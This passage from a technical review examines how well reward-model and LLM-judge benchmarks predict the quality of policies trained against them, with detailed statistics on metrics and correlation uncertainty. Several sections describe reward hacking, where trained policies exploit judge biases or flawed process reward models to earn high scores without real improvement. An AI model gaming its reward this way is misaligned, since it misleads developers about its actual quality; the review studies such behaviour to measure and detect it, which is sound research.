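A smaller check with a 7B policy gave similar but weaker results. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, and verdict-first did better than critique-first in three of four, but these figures come from the best checkpoint in each run.

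### When one judge grades another judge's policy

Most of these studies rely on a second judge to grade the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula that shows the problem:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

In reward hacking, training increases the bias term. Suppose a policy's true quality rises by 1 point, a bias shared by both judges adds 3 points, and a bias found only in the training judge adds 2. The training judge's score rises by 6 and the grader's by 4. The grader's score excludes the training judge's own bias, but three quarters of its increase still comes from the shared bias.

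Adding more graders reduces noise but leaves any bias they share. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same responses did not. A grader's error can also change as the policy changes, so a grader that agreed with people about the starting policy may be wrong about the trained one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem in successive versions of AI agents.

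The graders in the studies above were not always very independent of the training judges. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, ratings had the clearest advantage when GPT-OSS-20B was the training judge, and the grader was a larger model from the same family.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They graded its answers with a panel of models from three companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric criteria for medical questions, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

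This time the more accurate judge produced the better policy. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the medical policy was still improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test, at the end of training. With GPT-4o mini, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and it then lost a quarter of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini's 83% agreement was therefore a poor predictor of how often it would be wrong about what the policy learned next. One common mistake was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion.

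Even the better policy scored well only with graders that used the rubric. Strong judges that compared responses without it preferred the model from before training. The trained policy covered more of the rubric's points, but these judges found it less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The disagreement doesn't always appear. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) is a smaller study of a system that looks up information before answering. The system's gains held up under two judges from other model families that never saw the rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, people and judges favoured the trained policy by similar margins. A judge's approval can be evidence of improvement, but that evidence is much stronger when people, programs or known answers support it.

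Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no grader. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the same policy without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as it would with the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but it can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

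## Studies that compare metrics: pairwise accuracy, best-of-k, margin and calibration

In Lai and colleagues' experiment, two judges with almost the same pairwise accuracy led to very different policies. Another metric from the same kind of test might predict policy quality better, and several studies have compared the options. Most metrics predicted it about equally well, but calibration error had almost no predictive value. Which responses are included in the test seems to matter more than which metric is used.

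### Metrics that use only the order of the scores

Suppose a prompt has $N$ responses of known quality. Pairwise accuracy $A$ is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order. Kendall's $\tau$ subtracts the pairs in the wrong order before dividing:

$$A = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{N(N-1)/2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Without ties, $\tau = 2A - 1$, so the two contain the same information. Spearman's correlation uses $d_i$, the difference between a response's rank by score and its rank by quality:

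$$S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Because of the squaring, one response that is far out of place lowers $S$ more than several small swaps do.

Best-of-$k$ accuracy depends only on the top of the ranking. Each prompt has one correct response $y^+$ and $k-1$ wrong ones, and the scorer has to rate the correct one above all the others:

$$\text{best-of-}k \text{ accuracy} = P\Big(r(x,y^+) > \max_j r(x,y^-_j)\Big)$$

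Scorers P, Q and R show how these metrics differ. They rate four responses with true qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Scorer | Scores | Pairwise accuracy | $\tau$ | Spearman | Picks the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 100% | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Q | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.8 | no |
| R | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.8 | yes |

Only the last column separates Q from R, but it can't separate R from P.

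The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is for responses labelled simply correct or incorrect. It is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r^+ = r^-)$$

For a single prompt, AUC is the pairwise accuracy on correct-incorrect pairs. Over a whole dataset, AUC also compares responses to different prompts, so a scorer whose zero point shifts from prompt to prompt gets a lower AUC even if it ranks every prompt's responses perfectly. Frick and colleagues reduce this problem in PPE by rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

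Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine best-of-$k$ accuracy, which also depends on whether errors occur together. All the comparisons for a prompt involve the same correct response, so a scorer that underrates it may get several of them wrong. The table shows the results under three assumptions about the errors, when all the wrong responses are equally bad.

| Errors of a scorer with 90% pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-10 |
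|---|---|---|
| Independent between comparisons | 73% | 39% |
| Caused by equal normal noise on each response's score | 78% | 61% |
| Always on the same prompts | 90% | 90% |

### The Ties score as a margin test

None of these metrics depends on the size of the score gaps, which PPO and RLOO use directly. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does test the size of the gaps, using 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues want a reward model to prefer any correct answer to any wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

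The score combines two tests. One is whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The other compares the gap between correct and wrong answers with the spread among the correct ones. In symbols, with $c$ for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones, the reward model passes this second test if

$$\min_c r(c) - \max_w r(w) \;>\; \max_c r(c) - \min_c r(c)$$

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" at 6, 4 and 3, and the wrong answer "brown" at 2.5. The order is right, but the model fails the margin test because the gap between the lowest correct score and the wrong one is 0.5, while the correct scores spread over 3 points. Under RLOO, the advantages of "red" and "violet" would differ by six times as much as those of "violet" and "brown". Training would push the policy towards always saying "red" much more strongly than away from "brown". With scores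 of 4, 3.6, 3.4 and 2.5, the reward model would pass, because the gap would be 0.9 and the spread 0.6.

Doubling all the scores doubles both sides, so the result doesn't depend on a reward model's scale. The test is therefore also sensible for GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's scores.

There is little evidence yet that the Ties score predicts the quality of the policy. Malik and colleagues report their best result for each combination of 8-billion-parameter base model and training data. In these results, reward models built on Llama Instruct scored between 69% and 76% on Ties, and those built on Tulu scored between 49% and 64%. But reward models built on Llama Instruct also produced some of the worst policies in the PPO experiment. This isn't strong evidence against the test either, because the mismatch between reward model and policy may have hidden any benefit from better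 margins.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores implies a probability that the higher-scoring response is better. A calibrated scorer is right as often as its gaps imply. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ pairs into $M$ bins by the size of the gap, then compares actual accuracy with implied accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

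The Brier score is the average squared difference between the implied probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the scorer's preferred response was better and 0 if it wasn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Consider three made-up scorers:

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of pairs, with gaps that imply 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
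| The same scorer with every score tripled | 80% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Right on 50% of pairs, with gaps that imply 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The useless scorer in the last row has a perfect ECE because it is right exactly as often as its tiny gaps imply. Its Brier score is the worst of the three because the Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a scorer separates good responses from bad ones. PPE also reports a Brier score, but it measures how well a reward model ranks whole chat models, not calibration on single pairs.

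### Comparing the metrics in a simulation

Wen and colleagues compared these metrics in their experiment with ten reward models, using each model in turn as the gold model. They scored five responses to each prompt, computed the metrics and measured how well each metric predicted the quality of the resulting policy. They repeated this with 64 different draws of responses. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each metric and policy quality.

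| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation within a prompt | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation within a prompt | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Quality gained by best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| $\xi$ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
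| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Apart from ECE, the metrics predict policy quality almost equally well. Kendall's $\tau$ and accuracy on the same five responses should predict it equally well, because one is a simple function of the other when there are no ties. They still differ by about 0.01 in the table, so gaps of that size between other metrics probably mean nothing.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03. It helped more with choosing a single reward model. With best-of-n, the mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy (1 if that policy always ranks first) rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Choosing the proxy by expected calibration error (ECE) gave 0.36, hardly better than choosing at random.

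The $\xi$ correlation was the best predictor for both best-of-n and PPO, but it would be a risky metric for a leaderboard. To calculate it, you list the responses from worst to best by true quality and add up the jumps between neighbours' ranks $R_i$ under the scorer:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2 - 1}$$

A scorer that ranks everything backwards has the same small jumps as a perfect one, so it gets the same $\xi$. This caused no visible problem in this simulation, but a reward model trained on flipped labels could get an excellent $\xi$.

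With the total number of responses fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. People may also have to label the extra responses, and sorting five responses can take seven comparisons, while a pair takes one. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy labelling with a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

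### Why calibration error failed, and what it is still good for

Tripling every score changes expected calibration error (ECE), but not the response that best-of-n selects or the labels that DPO uses. PPO does use the size of the gaps between scores. But ECE takes the absolute value of each error, so a scorer whose gaps are too wide can get the same ECE as one whose gaps are too narrow, even though the two could have opposite effects on training.

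Calibration matters more when a developer acts on a scorer's confidence. Suppose a developer builds DPO pairs and discards any pair on which the scorer's confidence is below 90%. A calibrated scorer is right on at least 90% of the remaining pairs. If someone triples its scores, it will be right on only 68% of the pairs where its confidence is now 90%. A developer who sends uncertain pairs to human annotators will also send too few if the scorer is overconfident.

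Combining reward models also requires their score gaps to be on the same scale. Suppose a calibrated reward model scores response A 1 point above response B, while a second model scores B 3 points above A, but the second model's gaps are five times too wide. If the scores are added, B has the higher total. Dividing the second model's gap by five reduces it to 0.6 points, and A then has the higher total. This matters for methods that combine reward models to limit overoptimization, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

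If a scorer's gaps are all too wide by the same factor, a developer can estimate that factor from a small labelled set and divide by it, but this rescaling can't correct a wrong ranking. It therefore makes sense to compare scorers on ranking first and fix calibration afterwards.

### Two kinds of rank correlation

Spearman correlation was among the better predictors in Wen and colleagues' simulation, but it predicted almost nothing in PPE's human-judged trial. Wen and colleagues applied it to rankings of the responses to each prompt, while Frick and colleagues applied it in PPE to rankings of 20 chat models by their results over the whole test.

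Each of PPE's chat models appears in about 1,600 comparisons on average, so many of a scorer's errors cancel out when it ranks the models, but they remain in the labels that DPO learns from. Frick and colleagues give much the same explanation for why accuracy was the better predictor. Intermediate metrics, such as how closely a scorer agrees with people on how often one chat model beats another, had some predictive power but less than accuracy.

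On questions with checkable answers, they also measured the quality of the response the reward model scored highest as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They summarised the resulting curve by its highest point, its end point and its squared distance from perfect selection. A curve that rises and then falls shows that the reward model is selecting responses it overrates. These three measures generally predicted the Chatbot Arena results less well than accuracy and AUC. AUC had the highest correlations with those results, including on tests where other metrics showed no correlation.

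With only nine policies, these differences could be due to chance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations fell slightly for the human-preference metrics but didn't change for accuracy on checkable answers.

### RewardMATH: one correct solution against nine wrong ones

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model can do well on the maths pairs in RewardBench without checking the maths. In each pair, a person wrote the correct solution and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong one. People often skip steps, so the reward model can tell the two apart by how they are written.

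The RewardMATH benchmark has one correct and nine wrong solutions to each problem. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. A second metric, mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit when the correct solution ranks second or lower.

*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of maths models, reports that many reward models with over 95% accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs scored only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH, where the correct solution must outscore nine wrong ones. This stricter format can't explain the whole drop. A reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy and independent errors would still succeed 63% of the time. A score of 20% to 37% implies a pairwise accuracy of at most about 90%, or less if errors tend to occur together, so RewardMATH's pairs must also be harder.

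*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that most judges scored close to zero because they gave the same rating to correct and incorrect solutions. Only the GPT-4 family did better. All the judges tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's maths scores correlated only weakly. One top reward model on RewardBench, with 1.4 billion parameters, also overoptimized quickly in best-of-n. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which came first on RewardMATH, later produced one of the best policies in Frick and colleagues' trial. But RewardMATH differs from RewardBench in both its responses and its metric, so these results don't show which difference improved the correlation.

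### Sixteen ways to build the same test

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 public reward models on the same maths problems using 16 evaluation designs. The designs varied in the source of the correct solutions, the source of the wrong ones and the metric.

They compared each design with a measure of overoptimization. For each reward model, they selected solutions with best-of-$n$ for $n$ up to 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to the quality of the selected solutions. If $g$ is that curve and $f$ is the curve for the gold standard, the degree of overoptimization is

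$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the starting policy and $k$ is the largest distance tested. A reward model that achieved 60% of the gold standard's gain at every distance would have a $\gamma$ of 0.4, and a perfect one would have a $\gamma$ of 0. Despite the name, $\gamma$ measures any shortfall, even if quality never falls.

The table shows how well some of the designs predicted $\gamma$ when quality meant getting the right answer. The figures are squared correlations ($r^2$) for solutions from two policies.

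| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Metric | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a person | 1 by GPT-4 without preference training | pairwise | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 by a person | 1 by a random model | pairwise | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | pairwise | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4o, in 3 styles | best-of-4 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
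| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by random models | best-of-4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | average of pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | best-of-10 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | average of pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | every correct one above every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

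Rewriting the human solutions helped most, raising $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82 for the first policy with no change in the metric. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so before the rewriting, length alone was a strong clue to which was which. Adding more wrong solutions also helped, but only if they came from different models. Using three versions of one wrong solution in different styles, as RM-Bench does, worked poorly.

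The strict metrics predicted $\gamma$ better than the average of the pairs did. This is understandable, because $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n, which depends on the top of the ranking. The strong correlation between $\gamma$ and best-of-64 results on the same problems is close to circular, since both describe the same selection process. The correlation between $\gamma$ and PPO results is more informative, and its $r^2$ was still above 0.7.

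Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to track overoptimization. The test that best predicted PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with those results. Another test tracked overoptimization ($\gamma$) more closely, with an $r^2$ near 0.9, but its $r^2$ with PPO results was only 0.74. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a strict ranking.

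The drop is weak evidence, because those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.86, and with 14 reward models the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95. The warning is still reasonable, because a benchmark builder who keeps adjusting a test until it matches one optimization method will probably end up with a test that suits that method and few others.

The researchers also tested the design with three correct and three wrong responses on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, where GPT-4o mini judged the policy's responses, the design's rank correlation with results was above 0.6, but $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench's correlation with safety results was strongly negative.

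### Does the score survive a rewording?

Another approach is to change the test's text and see whether the scorer's preferences stay the same. *reWordBench* (2025) edits RewardBench examples in ways that should keep the meaning, or at least the ranking, such as paraphrasing them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes three families of these edits, one of which targets code, maths and safety prompts. A simple measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy:

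$$\Delta = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{edited}}$$

All the top RewardBench models that *reWordBench* tested were brittle under minor edits. Training against such a model could push a policy toward whichever wordings earn extra reward.

*reWordBench* also trained reward models with a regularization method that made their scores more consistent. Using these models for alignment led to better outputs, according to language-model judges. This suggests that robustness helps, though the method may also have improved the reward models in other ways. The experiment compared training methods, so it doesn't show that $\Delta$ can rank a varied set of reward models by the quality of the policies they produce.

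A robustness test also needs edits that ought to change the score, because a scorer that gave every response the same score would have a perfect $\Delta$ of 0 if ties counted as half. *Reward Under Attack* tested process reward models, which grade a maths solution step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often failed to detect reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A policy trained on these grades earned nearly perfect scores but got the maths right less than 4% of the time.

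Judges need such checks too, but few studies seem to have judges rank long lists of responses and then train a policy with each judge. The most promising alternative to accuracy for judges so far is Lai and colleagues' fidelity score, which also checks the judge's reasons.

### A better formula or your own policy's responses?

A developer with limited time could look for a benchmark with a better metric or test the candidate scorers on the policy's own responses. Wen and colleagues' simulation doesn't clearly favour either option. Scores on the starting policy's own responses predicted PPO results slightly better than scores on RewardBench's original responses, but predicted best-of-n results worse. Kim and colleagues' results support drawing responses from many models, but none of the designs in the table uses only the policy's own responses, so the results don't show which option is better.

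Having reward models choose among more than two responses doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will predict best-of-k results better. RewardBench 2 requires a choice among four responses, but across the 14 reasonably good reward models in Malik and colleagues' study, it predicted best-of-16 results no better than PPE's pairwise votes did. The two benchmarks also use different prompts and responses, and those differences could easily outweigh any advantage of the format.

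Testing a scorer on the policy's own responses shows how much quality it would add in best-of-n, through measures such as the recovery rate. No public benchmark can show this as well. For online RL, the same test is a useful first check, but it can miss problems that develop during training.

In domains with checkable answers, developers can sample 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts, grade them once, and calculate pairwise accuracy, best-of-k accuracy, tie rates and reward variance from the same scores. They don't have to choose a metric in advance, and can give most weight to the one that suits how they will use the scorer. Without checkable answers, people have to do the grading, and a public benchmark may be the only affordable way to narrow down the candidate scorers.

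## How strong the correlational evidence is

Most claims that a benchmark predicts policy quality rest on a correlation, often computed from fewer than twenty reward models or judges. The studies rarely report the correlation's uncertainty, but readers can estimate it roughly from the sample size.

### Intervals for the main correlations

The usual method is the Fisher transformation. It converts a correlation $r$ into a number $z$ whose random error is roughly normal, finds the interval there and converts the ends back:

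$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \tanh\left(z \pm \frac{1.96\,c}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of reward models or judges. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives $c = 1$ for Pearson correlations and $c = \sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$ for Spearman.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models. Fisher's transformation converts this to $z = 1.02$, with a 95% margin of $1.96/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.80. The interval for $z$ is therefore 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to correlations of 0.22 to 0.95.

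| Predictor and outcome | Correlation | Scorers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | 0.87 | 113 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE's headline figure and human votes after DPO | 0.77 | 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PPE accuracy on all human votes and the same outcome | 0.71 | 9 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| Judges' fidelity on HelpSteer3 and the policy after PPO | 0.95 | 7 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the policy after PPO | 0.37 | 7 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
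| Personalized RewardBench and the policy after PPO (Spearman) | 0.37 | 6 | −0.65 to 0.92 |

Only the RewardBench 2 figure is precise. The PPE trial is consistent with anything from a weak correlation to a nearly perfect one. Frick and colleagues describe their figures as rank correlations, and using the Spearman constant slightly widens the interval for 0.77, to 0.11–0.96.

These intervals assume that scores and outcomes are normally distributed, that the scorers are independent draws from the population a developer cares about, and that the researchers picked the metric before seeing the results. None of the studies fully meets these conditions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

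Deutsch and colleagues tested the Fisher formula on metrics for grading summaries. They randomly split the summarization systems and the documents in half, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. It did 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset. Even a correct 95% interval would do so only about 83% of the time, because the correlation in the second half also has random error, although Deutsch and colleagues use 95% as the target. Measured against 83%, the formula did well on two datasets and poorly on one.

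Intervals that accounted only for the choice of documents did worse, at 58% to 70%. Ma and colleagues rely on this kind of interval when they call their rankings statistically robust, but we can't learn from more questions whether six other reward models would give a similar correlation.

Comparing two predictors needs a different test, such as Williams' test, because both correlations come from the same policies. Lai and colleagues report correlations of 0.95 for fidelity and 0.37 for accuracy, and Williams' test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference. Without the one judge whose policy collapsed, the p-value is about 0.6. These results don't show that the two metrics are equally good, since Williams' test almost never detected a real difference between metrics in a simulation by Deutsch and colleagues. They recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two metrics'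 scores at random and counts how often this produces as large a gap.

### What happens in a narrower pool

A correlation also depends on how much the scorers differ. Suppose policy quality rises in a straight line with benchmark score, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere. Among scorers with similar scores, the scatter is as large as before, but the line has less room to rise. If $u$ is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow pool divided by that in the wide pool, the correlation becomes

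$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.87, benchmark scores account for 76% of the variance in policy quality, and the other 24% is scatter. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to 30% of its original value and the scatter stays the same, the variance the scores account for is multiplied by 0.09, falling from 76 units to about 7, against 24 of scatter. Benchmark scores then account for only 22% of the variance, and the correlation drops to 0.47, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

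Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models, three of them on flipped labels. Excluding those three reduces the standard deviation of RewardBench 2 scores from 18.1 points to 6.6, so $u$, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, is 0.36.

| Outcome | All 17 | Formula's prediction for 14 | Actual result for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.72 | 0.35 | −0.72 |

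Range restriction can explain the whole drop for best-of-16 but not the reversal for PPO, because $u$ is always positive and the formula never changes a correlation's sign. Chance is also unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The mismatch between the top-scoring reward models and the policy is a better explanation.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the negative correlation between RewardBench scores and votes in the PPE trial. If the true correlation among top reward models were 0.47, a sample of nine models would still show a negative correlation about 11% of the time.

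The same pattern had appeared earlier in machine translation. Automatic metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all the systems in a 2019 competition, but for some language pairs the correlation was close to zero or negative among the best four. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that four systems are too few for a meaningful correlation. For German to English, the metric BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human ratings among the top four systems, but 1 among the systems ranked second to fifth.

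A few very bad systems can create a strong correlation. One metric had a correlation of 0.92 across 22 English-to-German translation systems, but −0.01 when two outliers were removed. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes the same point about text generation in general.

The same thing happens in Malik and colleagues' PPO results. Removing the worst policy, which scored 38.0, lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.21. To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues suggest multiplying the median distance from the median outcome by 1.483 and flagging any outcome more than 2.5 times that far from the median. This rule flags three of the 17 policies, and the correlation among the other 14 is −0.15.

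One of those three came from the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, so dropping it would hide the benchmark's most important mistake. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the trimmed figure. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports both a correlation of 0.92 across 18 points and a main analysis of seven models, which leaves out the shared baselines that can strengthen a pooled correlation.

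### Choices that raise or lower the apparent link

Picking the best of many metrics makes the link look stronger than it is. Taken alone, a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a p-value of about 0.015, but Frick and colleagues calculated 74 correlations. The Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.91 to be significant. This correction is too strict for metrics that overlap as much as these do.

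Reusing the same models in many pairs makes the correlation look more certain than it is, though it doesn't push it in either direction. Wen and colleagues got 90 gold-proxy pairs from ten reward models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 for PPO. The confidence interval would be 0.45 to 0.73 if the pairs were independent, and −0.10 to 0.91 if they were worth only ten independent observations. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two in width.

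Many of the 113 reward models behind the RewardBench 2 figure are also not independent, because Malik and colleagues trained them from a few base models. This matters less, because even 30 independent models would give a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.94.

**Training only one policy per scorer** usually makes the link look weaker. Random differences between runs add noise that no benchmark can predict, so the observed correlation is roughly

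$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of outcome variance that isn't noise}}$$

If random seeds caused half the variance in policy scores, even a perfect benchmark would show a correlation of only 0.71. In the PPE trial, noise in the votes lowered the correlation by only around 4%, because the nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points and a typical error of about 5. The effect of seeds is unknown, and with only nine scores, it could also have raised the correlation by chance.

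In Malik and colleagues' study, random seeds alone could explain the differences between the policies from the nine well-matched reward models, so a benchmark that failed to predict the order of those policies might not be flawed.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint, which probably also weakens the link between benchmark scores and policy quality, because a reward model that is easy to exploit can then look as good as one that stays reliable.

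**Tuning the training settings for one scorer** can make the link between benchmark score and policy quality look stronger or weaker than it is. The link will look too strong if researchers tune on the reward model with the best benchmark score and reuse those settings for the others, and too weak if they tune on a low-scoring one. Malik and colleagues gave their top-scoring reward models extra runs, which should have made the benchmark look more predictive, but those reward models still did badly. Wen and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which avoids deliberately favouring any reward model, but the same settings can still suit some reward models better than others.

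The correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality probably looks stronger when a benchmark's builders test it themselves, even in good faith, because they choose the policy, the outcome and the competing benchmarks, and may keep revising a benchmark that fails the test. Ma and colleagues say that their benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy quality, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Malik and colleagues, however, published the PPO results that count against their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. It would help if other teams repeated these tests, particularly with reward models that the builders didn't choose.

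### A better test

In a convincing test, the builders of each benchmark would choose one metric and publish a predicted ranking of the scorers for each training setup before any training began. This would prevent anyone from searching through 74 correlations afterwards for a strong one. Shang and colleagues propose a candidate metric, a version of accuracy that gives more weight to errors that, according to their theory, will harm training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, it usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

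The forecasts should also have to beat some simple rules:

- choosing a scorer at random
- choosing one built on the same model as the policy
- choosing the one that does best in best-of-16 on the policy's own responses

The scorers should include judges, come from different teams and base models, and be ones that a developer might seriously use. A study needs about 29 scorers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a true correlation of 0.3. With nine scorers, it has that chance only if the true correlation is above about 0.8.

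Researchers would use each scorer to train at least three starting policies with both DPO and an online method such as GRPO. Shang and colleagues argue that a reward's usefulness depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm, so researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each combination before averaging. They would give every scorer the same tuning budget and select checkpoints by a rule set in advance.

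Repeated seeds are needed to measure the noise, but repeating every run may not be the best use of a limited budget. Suppose the budget allows 90 runs in one setup, the true correlation is 0.5, and half the variance between single runs is noise. Testing 90 scorers with one run each would detect the correlation about 93% of the time, while testing 30 scorers with three runs each would detect it about 67% of the time. A better design would include as many different scorers as possible and repeat perhaps a third of the runs.

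More test prompts would also help. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) got narrower intervals by scoring each system on the whole test set instead of only the examples people had judged. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that larger samples of human judgments gave more stable correlations. But in Deutsch and colleagues' data, the choice of systems caused more of the uncertainty than the choice of documents, so extra prompts can't replace extra scorers.

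Researchers should use human judgments and tests with checkable answers to determine which policies are best, since a language-model grader could share a training judge's biases. They could then calculate confidence intervals by resampling both scorers and prompts, the method Deutsch and colleagues found most reliable overall. They should also report how much worse the policy produced with each benchmark's top-ranked scorer was than the best policy tested, because a developer choosing one scorer needs that number more than a correlation.

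Testing thirty scorers with three starting policies and two algorithms would take 180 training runs, before any repeats. Frick and colleagues collected about 1,000 votes per model in the PPE trial, so the same precision for 180 policies would take roughly 180,000 votes. Using human votes for only one starting policy and one algorithm, and checkable tests for the rest, would reduce that to about 30,000 votes, two and a half times as many as in the PPE trial.
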